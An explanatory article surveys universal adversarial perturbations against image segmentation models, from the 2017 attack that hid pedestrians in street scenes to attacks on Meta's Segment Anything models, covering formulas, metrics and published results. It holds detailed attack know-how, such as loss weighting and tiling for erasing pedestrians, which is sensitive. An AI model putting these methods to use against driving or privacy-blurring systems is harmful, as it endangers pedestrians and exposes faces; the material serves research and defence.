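# Universal adversarial perturbations against image segmentation models and what they cost

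## What is a segmentation model, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a faint, fixed pattern of pixel changes that makes a computer-vision model fail on most images it is added to. Attackers compute the older kind of adversarial perturbation for a single image. Researchers first found universal perturbations for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. In 2017 they extended the idea to segmentation models, which divide a picture into regions and are used in automated driving, video surveillance, robotics and photo editing.

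### Two kinds of segmentation

A semantic segmentation model assigns each pixel in an image one class from a fixed list. *Semantic Image Segmentation with DeepLab in TensorFlow* (Chen and Zhu, 2018) gives "road", "sky", "person" and "dog" as typical labels. It uses the portrait mode of Google's Pixel 2 phone as an example, which keeps the subject sharp and blurs the rest. The effect works only if the subject's outline is accurate, so the model must locate the subject much more precisely than it would need to just to decide that a photograph contains a person.

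Promptable segmentation needs no such list, because the user indicates what to segment with a prompt, which can be a point, a box, a rough mask or a phrase. The model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to the indicated thing. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) defined the task and released Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). Prompts can be ambiguous. For example, a click on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it. The task therefore requires only a reasonable mask for at least one of the candidates, and SAM can return three masks for one click, each with a confidence score. In the Cutouts feature of Instagram's video app Edits, a user taps regions to include or exclude, and a later version of the model, SAM 2.1, then follows the object through the clip (Meta, 2025).

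A click in SAM or SAM 2 selects one object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and finds every matching object in an image or short video. Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025) lists a ready-made template for pixelating faces and licence plates among the uses. Any face the model misses in that process stays visible.

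### Encoder and decoder

Both kinds of model usually have two main parts. An encoder turns the image into a low-resolution grid of numbers that represents what is in the picture and roughly where. A decoder turns that grid into a map at the resolution of the image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) attacks an early example, FCN-8s. Its encoder is an image classifier (VGG16) with the final layers converted to keep a spatial layout. Its decoder enlarges the encoder's output step by step, while two side paths bring in finer detail from earlier layers.

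SAM adds a third, small part that encodes the prompt. The heavy image encoder runs once per image, and its output, the embedding, stays in memory. The prompt encoder and mask decoder then combine that embedding with each new prompt, such as a click, in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. In SAM 3, the detector that finds objects and the tracker that follows them through a video share one vision encoder. The detector also computes a single score for whether the named concept appears anywhere in the image, and multiplies every candidate object's score by it. All the masks for an image therefore depend on the same encoder output, which makes the encoder an obvious place to attack.

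### Measuring a segmentation: mIoU

Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual measure of how well a predicted region fits the reference region. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) gives the IoU for each class as TP / (TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to the class, and FN the number of pixels of the class that it misses. The average over all classes is the mean IoU (mIoU).

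Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which 20 show a pedestrian and 80 show road. The model labels 24 pixels "pedestrian" and is right about 16 of them, so that class has 16 true positives (TP), 8 false positives (FP) and 4 false negatives (FN). An attack then makes the model label every pixel "road".

| Prediction | Pedestrian IoU | Road IoU | mIoU | Pixels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 16/28 = 0.57 | 72/84 = 0.86 | 0.71 | 88% |
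| Everything "road" | 0/20 = 0 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0.40 | 80% |

The share of correct pixels barely changes, although the model has missed the one object that matters. The mIoU falls by almost half because it gives small and large classes equal weight. Researchers typically add up each class's pixel counts over the whole test set before computing its IoU, so mIoU is not an average of per-image scores. A promptable model may have no classes, in which case researchers average the IoU over objects, comparing each predicted mask with its reference mask.

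### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small changes to an image that an attacker calculates to make a model's output wrong. Deep networks withstand random noise fairly well, as Metzen and colleagues note, but they fail on calculated changes that a person can hardly see.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel value. An ordinary 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each number to move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A pixel with the values 120, 64 and 250 may end up anywhere within 112–128, 56–72 and 242–255 (no value can exceed 255). The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change every value in the image by the full 8 levels at once. An image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about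 6.3 million such values.

Undefended models fail at budgets well below 8/255. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, searched for the smallest perturbation that makes a model mislabel 99% of an image's pixels. On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the average size was below 1/255 for every model they tested. An 8-bit file cannot store differences smaller than 1/255, so an attacker who had to save the image in that format could not reproduce such a perturbation exactly.

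### Computing a perturbation for one image

The standard attack on a single image is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from zero or from random noise and improves the perturbation δ in small steps. The version that Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) use in *TsallisPGD* amounts to this update:

δ(t+1) = clip( δ(t) + α · sign( ∇L( f(x + δ(t)), y ) ) )

- x is the original image, and f(x + δ(t)) is the model's output for the image with the current perturbation.
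- y is the correct segmentation. An attacker rarely has it, and can use the model's own output on the clean image as a stand-in.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For segmentation the attacker averages it over all pixels.
- ∇L is the gradient: for each value in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little.
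- sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same amount however steep or shallow its slope.
- α is the step size.
- clip pushes any entry of δ that has left the range from −ε to +ε back to its edge. A second clip keeps x + δ a valid image.

If a pixel's red value starts at 120, with ε at 8 levels and α at 2, four positive gradients in a row raise it to 122, 124, 126 and then 128. A fifth would raise it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If changes elsewhere in the image then make the gradient negative, the value drops to 126.

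The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and cruder attack, takes a single step of size ε. That step would be the best possible one if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Because the loss isn't linear, attackers take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

Each of those steps requires computation. A forward pass runs the image through the model's layers and produces the output and the loss. Using the model requires only a forward pass. A backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer. Engineers use the same procedure in training to work out how to adjust the weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses it to adjust the pixels.

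One gradient step therefore needs at least one forward and one backward pass, and the backward pass uses a lot of memory because it needs the forward pass's intermediate results. Rony and colleagues put the memory at about 22 GiB for one large segmentation network and one full-size Cityscapes image. They write that a many-step attack on larger models takes tens or even hundreds of seconds per image on a graphics processor. Adding a finished pattern to an image takes only one addition per value and needs neither pass.

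### The attacker's aim and access

The update above is untargeted. It raises the loss against the correct segmentation and leaves open what the model will output instead. In a targeted attack, y is a segmentation of the attacker's choosing, and a minus sign replaces the plus so that each step brings the output closer to it. Croce and colleagues illustrate this with a budget of 2/255, at which an ordinary model labels a whole photograph "grass" or "sky", as the attacker prefers. A subtler target keeps the model's own map and removes only the pedestrians. (Readers of the 2017 paper should know that Metzen and colleagues call FGSM targeted, although the method they describe only lowers the probability of the true class. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) has the usual term, untargeted.)

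The attack as described is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients in the backward pass. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the gradients. One workaround is to compute the perturbation on a different model, perhaps one trained on similar data for the purpose, and hope that it also works on the target model, an effect researchers call transfer. Attackers often don't need this workaround for the Segment Anything series, because Meta has published the weights of both SAM and SAM 3, so anyone attacking an unmodified copy has white-box access.

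### Why many pixels are harder to attack than one label

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change one decision. A segmentation model makes a separate decision for each pixel, and a Cityscapes image has more than two million pixels. The attack loss is summed over all of them, which can make the attack harder in two ways.

First, raising one input value may push one output pixel towards the wrong class and its neighbour back towards the right one, so the two effects cancel in the total gradient. Cross-entropy makes this worse because pixels that are already misclassified still contribute to the gradient. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at one pixel, which the attack still has to flip, and 0.01 at another, which is already misclassified. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability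 of that class. The misclassified pixel therefore contributes 0.99 to the gradient, 99 times as much as the 0.01 from the pixel the attack still has to flip.

There are several ways to fix this. In their targeted attack, Metzen and colleagues set the loss to zero wherever the model already predicts the desired class with a confidence above 0.75. Croce and colleagues drop every misclassified pixel from the loss, a method they call masked cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues multiply each pixel's contribution by p to the power 1 − q, where the attacker chooses q. The two pixels in the example count equally at q = 0, and at q = −1 the ratio reverses, so the pixel that is still correct counts 99 times as much. Their attack starts with q below zero to focus on the most confident pixels, then raises it towards 1, where the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

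The choice of loss greatly affects how strong an attack is. Croce and colleagues attacked one specially hardened model at 12/255 with several methods, allowing each 300 steps. CosPGD, an earlier segmentation attack, left 56.6% of the pixels correct, while masked cross-entropy left 31.5%. High accuracy under attack can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. According to Matyasko and colleagues, researchers came to believe that segmentation models were inherently more robust than classifiers because early attacks converged slowly, and stronger attacks later showed them to be about as vulnerable.

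The second difficulty comes from the network rather than the loss. Each output pixel depends on a wide region of the input, its receptive field, and the receptive fields of neighbouring outputs overlap almost entirely. Noise designed to change the prediction at one pixel therefore also affects the predictions around it. The surrounding image can also undo local damage, because segmentation models use neighbouring pixels and the wider scene to smooth or correct their local predictions (*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, 2026). Metzen and colleagues concluded from the overlap that presumably fewer perturbations work against a segmentation model than against a classifier. They write that, before their experiments, it was unclear whether a single pattern that works for all images existed.

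## What makes a perturbation universal?

A universal perturbation has to work on images that the attacker has never seen. Later work mostly follows the definition that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues gave in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). They wrote it for image classifiers. A pattern δ is universal for a model f if it meets two conditions:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

P[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ s, for an image x drawn at random from D

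- ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change that δ makes to any pixel value, so the first line is the perturbation budget.
- f(x) is the model's label for the clean image, and f(x + δ) is its label once the attacker has added the pattern.
- D is the distribution of images, meaning the population they come from, such as all natural photographs or all street scenes from a car's camera.
- s is the share of images on which the pattern has to work. The usual wording is "most images", with no agreed number. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) uses 60% in one of its tests.

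The second condition compares the model's output on the perturbed image with its output on the original image, not with the true label. If a model labels a wolf as a dog and the perturbation changes the label to "wolf", the model still counts as fooled on that image.

### One pattern for most images

Image-specific attacks also succeed on most images, so a high s doesn't make an attack universal. The difference lies in the order of the quantifiers "for most" and "there is":

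- Image-specific: for most images x, there is a pattern δ within the budget that changes f(x).
- Universal: there is a pattern δ within the budget that changes f(x) for most images x.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. An attacker can compute it in advance and add it to each new image, whereas an image-specific perturbation can't be computed until the attacker has the image. *SAM Meets UAP* (2023), which extends universal attacks to SAM, describes them as more practical for this reason but also harder to make.

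Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, express the same difference through the loss L that an attacker can cause:

image-specific risk = average over x of [ maximum over δ of L(x + δ) ]

universal risk = maximum over δ of [ average over x of L(x + δ) ]

Suppose there are only three images and the budget allows only three patterns, with these losses:

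| Pattern | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

An image-specific attacker uses A on image 1, B on image 2 and C on image 3, for an average loss of 7.7. A universal attacker must use one pattern for all three images. The best choice is C, with an average loss of 5.0, although it is not the strongest pattern for image 1 or image 2. The universal risk can never exceed the image-specific risk, because an attacker who can choose a pattern for each image can always choose the same one every time. Attackers can also use one pattern for each small group of images, and Mummadi and colleagues show that the risk falls or stays level each time the group size doubles.

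Using one pattern for every image weakens an attack by an amount that depends on the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2023) measured this in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, using SAM with one click per object. The mIoU on clean images was 59.9%. At a budget of 1/255, image-specific perturbations cut it to 16.7%, while a universal one only cut it to 59.0%. At 8/255 the results were closer, with 7.3% for image-specific perturbations and 11.2% for the universal one.

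The formal definition is based on how many images a perturbation fools, but attack algorithms usually maximise an average loss, which can rise without more images being fooled. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a pattern can reach a high average by making the model extremely wrong on a few images without affecting the rest. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap the loss of each image at −log 0.2. Once the model's probability for the correct class has fallen to 0.2, lowering it further does not increase the loss.

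### The first universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their patterns one image at a time:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros and a set of images.
2. Add the current pattern to the next image. If the label already changes, move on.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra change that pushes this image, with the pattern already on it, across the model's decision boundary (the border between images with one label and images with another). For this step they used DeepFool, an existing image-specific attack.
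4. Add the extra change to the pattern and bring the result back within the budget.
5. At the end of the set, work out the share of images whose label now changes. Stop if it exceeds the target, and otherwise go through the set again.

Several passes help because a change that fools one image can undo the effect on another.

They ran this with 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255 on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, on 50,000 validation images the algorithm had not used. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) later measured how random noise within the same budget affects the same networks.

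| Classifier | Its own universal pattern | Pattern from VGG-19 | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 57.2% | 12.9% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 64.0% | 12.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 53.6% | 10.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.5% | 8.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 58.0% | 9.0% |

Fooling rates on new images were at most two percentage points below those on the images the algorithm had used, so the patterns generalized beyond that set. Even 500 images, fewer than one per class, gave a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images, although that is well short of "most". When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images, the algorithm returned a clearly different pattern each time, so the patterns are not unique.

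Later methods have improved on these rates. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, call the original algorithm slow because it handles one image at a time and uses DeepFool, which is itself among the slower attacks. Methods that update the pattern directly with gradients reached 97.4% on VGG-16, compared with the original 78.3%.

### Measuring success on a segmentation

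The fooling rate is not a useful measure for segmentation. A segmentation counts as changed if even one pixel changes class, so harmless noise could score close to 100%. Requiring every pixel to change would be no better, since an attack that erases all the pedestrians but leaves the road unchanged would count as a failure.

Mopuri and colleagues proposed a generalised fooling rate that works with any performance measure M whose highest value is R:

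GFR = ( R − M( f(x + δ), f(x) ) ) / R

For a classifier, with accuracy as M, the generalised fooling rate is the ordinary fooling rate. For segmentation, with mIoU as M, it is 1 minus the mIoU between the model's maps before and after the attack. Like the ordinary rate, it doesn't take the ground truth into account. Attacks on the Segment Anything series are mostly reported using the mIoU against reference masks instead, which can give a different impression of an attack's effect. On a version of FCN-8s, random noise produced a generalised fooling rate of 9.2% but lowered the mIoU against the reference only from 65.5% to 64.3%. Many of the changes evidently did no harm, as when a pixel moves from one wrong class to another or from a wrong class to the right one. The strongest universal pattern produced a generalised fooling rate of 67.2% and lowered the mIoU against the reference to 28.1%.

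Authors also describe a drop in mIoU either in percentage points or relative to the clean score, which always makes it sound worse. For example, a drop from 65.5% to 28.1% is about 37 points, or 57% of the clean score.

A targeted attack needs another measure, because a low mIoU shows only that the output is wrong. Metzen and colleagues count the share of pixels that take the class the attacker chose for them. They made a universal pattern on FCN-8s to force the segmentation map of one particular street onto every image, then tried it on another network, PSPNet. The pattern transferred very well as an untargeted attack, reducing the IoU with the true segmentation from 75.8% to 8.8%, but it failed as a targeted attack because the IoU with the attacker's map was only 9.5%.

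Metzen and colleagues use two measures of how well an attack hides one class, such as pedestrians: the share of pedestrian pixels that the attack moves to another class, and the share of all other pixels that keep their class. Both are needed, because a pattern that turned the whole picture into sky would hide every pedestrian, but anyone watching the output would notice. Both measures use the model's output on the clean image as the baseline, so a pedestrian the model had already missed doesn't count as hidden.

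SAM 3 may return several objects for a phrase, or none. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) therefore reports average precision (AP), which depends on how many objects the model finds with well-fitting masks and how many it wrongly adds. The paper's universal pattern lowered the average AP from 59.4% to 18.7%. The paper also reports a second score, cgF1, on datasets that include phrases for things absent from the picture.

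### Universal over images, prompts, frames or models

In the original definition, only the image varies. Promptable and video models add other things that vary, and a pattern can be universal over one of them but not another.

In its basic sense, "universal" means that a perturbation works across images, always within some population of them. Metzen and colleagues computed their street-map pattern on Cityscapes, and it caused 91% of pixels in unseen Cityscapes images to be given the attacker's class. The figure was 78% on CamVid, another set of driving scenes.

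Croce and Hein's main attack on SAM is universal over prompts but not over images. They compute a new perturbation for each image, but target the image encoder's output, which all prompts share, so the same perturbed image works against both clicks and boxes. According to *DarkSAM* (2024), older universal attacks on segmentation can't be reused directly because they rely on a class label for every pixel, and promptable models have no such labels.

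"Universal over prompts" can be read more or less strictly. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) define a universal perturbation for SAM 2 as one that works for all prompts. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) go further in the optimisation. For each kind of prompt, they search for the one that best resists the attack and train the pattern against it. But both papers report average mIoU, and a low average doesn't prove that the attack works for every prompt.

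SAM 2 makes universality over video frames harder to achieve, even though neighbouring frames look alike, because it segments each frame using stored features from earlier ones. In the 2025 study, perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video did little damage when the frames before it were clean. The attacker has to add the pattern to many frames and also corrupt the stored features. DarkSAM, an attack designed for single images, cut SAM's mIoU by 98% relative to the clean score but SAM 2's by only 22%.

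**Models.** Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because they also fooled other classifiers, as the VGG-19 column in the table shows. The definition doesn't require this transfer, since f is a single model. Transfer between segmentation models can be weak. Croce and Hein found that a pattern that ruined SAM's masks at 8/255 left the output of SEEM, another promptable model, mostly stable.

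Transferring an existing pattern to a new model is also different from reusing the method to make a new pattern. Wang and colleagues reran several older attacks on SAM 3, with the same data and budget as their own attack. The method from the 2025 SAM 2 paper lowered the average AP only from 59.4% to 56.8%. A method that produces a strong universal pattern for one model can therefore produce a nearly useless one for its successor, even with full access to the new weights.

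### Noise, generators and patches

Random noise meets half of the definition because it stays within the budget and doesn't depend on the image, but it rarely changes the output. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared random and universal perturbations of equal overall strength (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) on CaffeNet. The random ones fooled the network on 10% of images, and the universal one did so on 85%. A universal perturbation may look like noise to a person, but its effect comes from the particular arrangement of its values.

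A generator is a neural network that an attacker trains to output perturbations. Whether those perturbations are universal depends on the generator's input. If the input is the image, the generator outputs a new pattern for that image, so the attack is image-specific, even though it needs only a forward pass and no gradient steps on the image. If the input is random numbers, the output can be a universal pattern. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes generators that turn each new set of random numbers into a different universal pattern. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) compares the two types against FCN-8s on Cityscapes. In three settings, the universal patterns reduced mIoU to 12.8%, 4.0% and 2.1%, and the image-specific ones reduced it to 6.9%, 2.1% and 0.4%.

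A visible patch, such as a printed square on a wall, can also be the same in every image. But a patch can change pixels completely within a small area, whereas a universal perturbation can change every pixel in the image only slightly.

### Borderline cases

A pattern that works for only one fixed camera is universal if D is the set of images from that camera, but not if D is street scenes in general. Metzen and colleagues describe such a case, in which an attacker takes the model's output for an empty shop and makes a pattern that reproduces it during a burglary. Mummadi and colleagues mention another, in which a semi-transparent sticker on a camera in effect adds the same pattern to each picture. Both attacks could be serious without working anywhere else, so a claim of universality needs to name the population of images.

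A perturbation is universal only if it also works on images that weren't used to compute it, so it must be tested on images outside the training set, however large that set is. When Metzen and colleagues tried to hide pedestrians, they succeeded almost completely on the training images even with the smallest training sets, but their results on new images depended heavily on the number of training images.

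Adjusting the strength for each image also departs from the definition. In one experiment on hardening a classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the pattern's direction fixed but scaled it for each image by the smallest factor that fooled the model. They call this a slightly modified notion of universal perturbation. An attacker who did the same would have to consult the model about each new image. Clipping pixel values at 0 and 255 matters less, because although the change varies a little from image to image, the attacker needs no information from the model to make it.

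Varying image size is a bigger problem, because a pattern has a fixed width and height. Croce and Hein computed theirs at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, stretched it to fit each picture, and included the stretching in the optimisation. The pattern stays image-agnostic because the stretching depends on the picture's size, not its content.

Resizing the picture after the attacker has added the pattern can erase the pattern. Suppose neighbouring pixels of the pattern alternate between +8 and −8 like a chessboard, and a website halves the picture's width and height by averaging blocks of two by two pixels. Each block of the pattern then averages (8 − 8 + 8 − 8)/4 = 0, so the pattern disappears. A pattern whose values were constant within each block would survive at full strength. The chessboard pattern may well be universal for the network alone, but it isn't for the website, where f also includes the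 resizing step.

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* measures this kind of survival as a separate property. It applies random rotations, scalings, shears, shifts and brightness changes to a pattern and counts how many of the altered versions still reach the 60% threshold.

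## How did the first universal attack on segmentation work?

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) made a network miss most of the pedestrians in street scenes. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, they hid over 85% of the pixels that the network had labelled as people and kept the labels of over 97% of the other pixels, but they had to compute a new perturbation for each image. About a month later, the same four researchers, from Bosch and the University of Freiburg, released a second paper (Metzen and colleagues, 2017) that replaced those perturbations with one fixed pattern. They presented this universal attack at the International Conference on Computer Vision later that year.

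They wanted a single pattern because an attacker who places something in front of a camera has to decide what it looks like before the camera takes the picture. Computing a perturbation for each image is also hard because a driving camera may deliver 20 images a second, as Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*.

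### Two false segmentations

An untargeted attack often produces a segmentation that looks broken, and a person watching the output would notice. Metzen and colleagues therefore used two ways of choosing the false output in advance.

A static target is one fixed segmentation that the attacker wants the network to output for every image, such as the map of the empty shop in the burglary example. This suits a camera that doesn't move. In a moving car, the scene keeps changing, so a fixed segmentation would soon look wrong.

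A dynamic target changes with the image. The attacker runs the network on the clean image, takes the resulting map and removes one class, such as pedestrians, while leaving the rest as it was. This leaves holes in the map. Each pixel in a hole takes the class of the nearest pixel that isn't a pedestrian. Here is how that works in a single row of six pixels:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
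| Network's output | road | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pedestrian | pavement |
| Target | road | road | road | pavement | pavement | pavement |

In a full image the search runs in every direction, so a person's legs may be relabeled as road and the head as the building behind. Bär and colleagues tried this target on ICNet, a faster network, computing a separate perturbation for each image. In their two examples, one with pedestrians and one with cars, the filled areas looked plausible and the other classes stayed intact. They also named the two targets the stationary segmentation mask method (SSMM) and the dynamic nearest neighbor method (DNNM), which some later papers use.

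The attacker needs target maps only for the images used to compute the pattern. To attack a new image, the attacker adds the finished pattern.

### One update for all the training images

The computation resembles the PGD update for a single image. The attacker starts from a pattern of zeros and repeats this step:

δ(t+1) = clip( δ(t) − α · sign( (1/m) · Σₖ ∇L( f(xₖ + δ(t)), yₖ ) ) )

- xₖ is the k-th of m training images, and yₖ is its target map. For a static target, all the yₖ are the same map.
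- The sign before α is minus because the attack is targeted.
- α is the step size, which Metzen and colleagues set to one level out of 255.
- Σₖ adds up the gradients of all m images, and 1/m turns the sum into an average.

The attack averages the gradients across images before taking the sign, so an image with a large gradient counts for more than one with a small gradient. Suppose three images give gradients of +0.6, −0.1 and −0.2 for the same value in the pattern. The average is +0.1, so the step lowers that value by one level. This helps the attack on the first image and slightly hurts it on the other two. The original algorithm for classifiers did not average gradients across images.

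Metzen and colleagues ran 60 of these steps, each with a forward and a backward pass for every training image. A value can reach the edge of a 10/255 budget in ten steps, so values had plenty of time to change direction. Once the pattern is made, the attacker needs no access to the network. The same is true of recent attacks. The one in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, for example, requires the model's weights only while the attacker is making the pattern.

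Pixels within an image also require conflicting changes to the pattern, so the 0.75 rule from the first section ignores those already predicted as their target class with a probability above 0.75. A pixel at 0.9 is ignored, while one at 0.6 still counts. If a later step lowers the first pixel to 0.7, it counts again. With a dynamic target, most of the background matches the target from the start, so a confident background pixel has no influence until the pattern lowers its probability below the threshold.

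### Weighing hiding against preserving

The dynamic target has two aims, to hide the pedestrians and to preserve everything else, and pedestrians usually cover only a small part of the picture. Metzen and colleagues therefore gave the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = (1/N) · [ ω · (sum of ℓ over pedestrian pixels) + (1 − ω) · (sum of ℓ over all other pixels) ]

Here N is the number of pixels, ℓ is the cross-entropy at one pixel, and ω is a number between 0 and 1. At ω = 1 the background has no effect on the attack, and at ω = 0 the attack only preserves the background. At ω = 0.5 every pixel has the same weight, which gives the same pattern as the ordinary loss because halving a gradient doesn't change its sign.

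Suppose pedestrians cover 1% of an image. With equal weights, the background outweighs them by 99 to 1. At ω = 0.99 the two groups balance exactly, since 1 × 0.99 equals 99 × 0.01. At ω = 0.9999, the value that Metzen and colleagues settled on, the pedestrians outweigh the background by about 101 to 1. (These ratios leave out the 0.75 rule, which removes many pixels from both sums.)

### Repeating a tile

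A pattern for a colour image of 1,024 by 512 pixels has 1,572,864 values to adjust. With so many, the pattern can overfit, meaning that it becomes tuned to peculiarities of the training images and works worse on new ones.

To limit overfitting, Metzen and colleagues computed a smaller tile and repeated it across the image. Each value in the tile then has to work in several places, and the update averages the gradient over those places as well as over the images. For hiding pedestrians, they used a tile of 512 by 512 pixels, which fits twice, side by side, and halves the number of free values. A tile of 256 by 256 pixels would fit eight times and reduce the number of free values to an eighth.

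Tiling the perturbation helps hide pedestrians because the attacker doesn't know where they will be in a new image. A static target has sky and road in fixed places, so tiling suits it less well, and Metzen and colleagues didn't use it there.

### The same street for every image

Metzen and colleagues attacked an FCN-8s network that they had trained on the 2,975 training images of Cityscapes. They shrank all images from 2,048 by 1,024 to 1,024 by 512 pixels to save computation. Without an attack, the network reached a mean IoU of 64.8% on the 500 validation images. They computed the patterns on the same training images and tested them on the validation images.

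The static target was the reference segmentation of an arbitrary street in Mönchengladbach. This is a harder test than the burglary, where most of the real scene already matches the target. The table gives the share of pixels to which the network assigned the target's class.

| Budget | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| 5/255 | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| 10/255 | 92.7% | 91.0% |
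| 20/255 | 97.2% | 96.3% |

The pattern works almost as well on new images as on the training images. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large number of training images and to using the same target for all of them. They considered a noise level of 10/255 a good compromise because people notice such noise only when they look closely.

The lower figures are less impressive than they look, because street scenes resemble each other. With road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, many pixels match the target before any attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) made several networks output the segmentation of another Cityscapes street, and suggest that this overlap explains why only about half of the pixels ended up wrong.

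If half of the pixels also matched the Mönchengladbach street from the start, the pattern at 2/255 would have gained only about 11 of the 50 percentage points available. At 10/255 it would have gained 41 of the 50, so the main result would still hold. The measure also counts pixels rather than objects, so large areas such as road and buildings dominate it.

### Erasing the pedestrians

For the dynamic target, Metzen and colleagues used the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians. The columns show the share of pedestrian pixels hidden and the share of other pixels preserved, as in the previous section.

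| Budget | Hidden, training | Hidden, validation | Preserved, training | Preserved, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 40% | 34% | 95% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 93% | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 100% | 92% | 87% | 86% |
| 20/255 | 100% | 93% | 89% | 87% |

The pattern hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels in new images at 10/255, although it contained no information about where the pedestrians were. It also changed the class of about one background pixel in seven. Metzen and colleagues concede that anyone examining the output map closely would probably be suspicious of its patchy look.

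The earlier image-specific attack had preserved over 97% of the background at the same budget, but the experiments differed in more than the number of patterns. Fischer and colleagues also used a less accurate version of the network, ran only about 12 steps per image and gave no extra weight to hiding objects.

The choice of ω largely determines the balance between the two aims. These are the results on validation images at 10/255:

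| ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The first increase in weighting hides 29 percentage points more of the pedestrian pixels and disturbs 2 points more of the background. The last increase hides 4 points more and disturbs 3 points more. The background covers far more pixels than the pedestrians do, so in an image with 1% pedestrians, going from no weighting to 0.9999 hides about 2,700 more pedestrian pixels but disturbs about 52,000 more background pixels.

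An attacker who wants to deceive an automatic brake may accept that, since the brake depends on detecting pedestrians and no one may be watching the map. But the 92% figure is a share of pixels, so it doesn't show how many pedestrians disappeared completely or whether the remaining fragments would still trigger the brake. Metzen and colleagues tested only the segmentation network.

### Where overfitting sets in

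The two kinds of failure have different causes. The attack succeeded almost completely on its training images for every tile size and for sets of 100 to 1,700 images, so the pedestrians it missed in new images are mostly a result of overfitting. Smaller tiles and more training images reduced these misses. Doubling the budget from 10/255 to 20/255 barely helped, because the pattern already hid nearly everything in the training images.

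Below 10/255, the problem is instead that the budget is too small for the task. At 2/255, the pattern hid only 40% of the pedestrian pixels even in the images used to compute it.

The attack damaged almost the same share of background pixels in training images (13%) as in validation images (14%), so overfitting can't explain the damage. The damage generally grew as the attack hid more pedestrians, and smaller tiles made it worse. Metzen and colleagues suspected that the tiled pattern had too little freedom or that the optimisation was too simple. In the same experiment, image-specific perturbations hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly. A budget of 10/255 is therefore enough for any one image, and the difficulty is finding a single pattern that works for all of them.

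A larger training set also requires more computation and more queries to the network, which may cost the attacker money or attract attention. The images are easy to get, because the method needs no human labels and any collection of street pictures could work.

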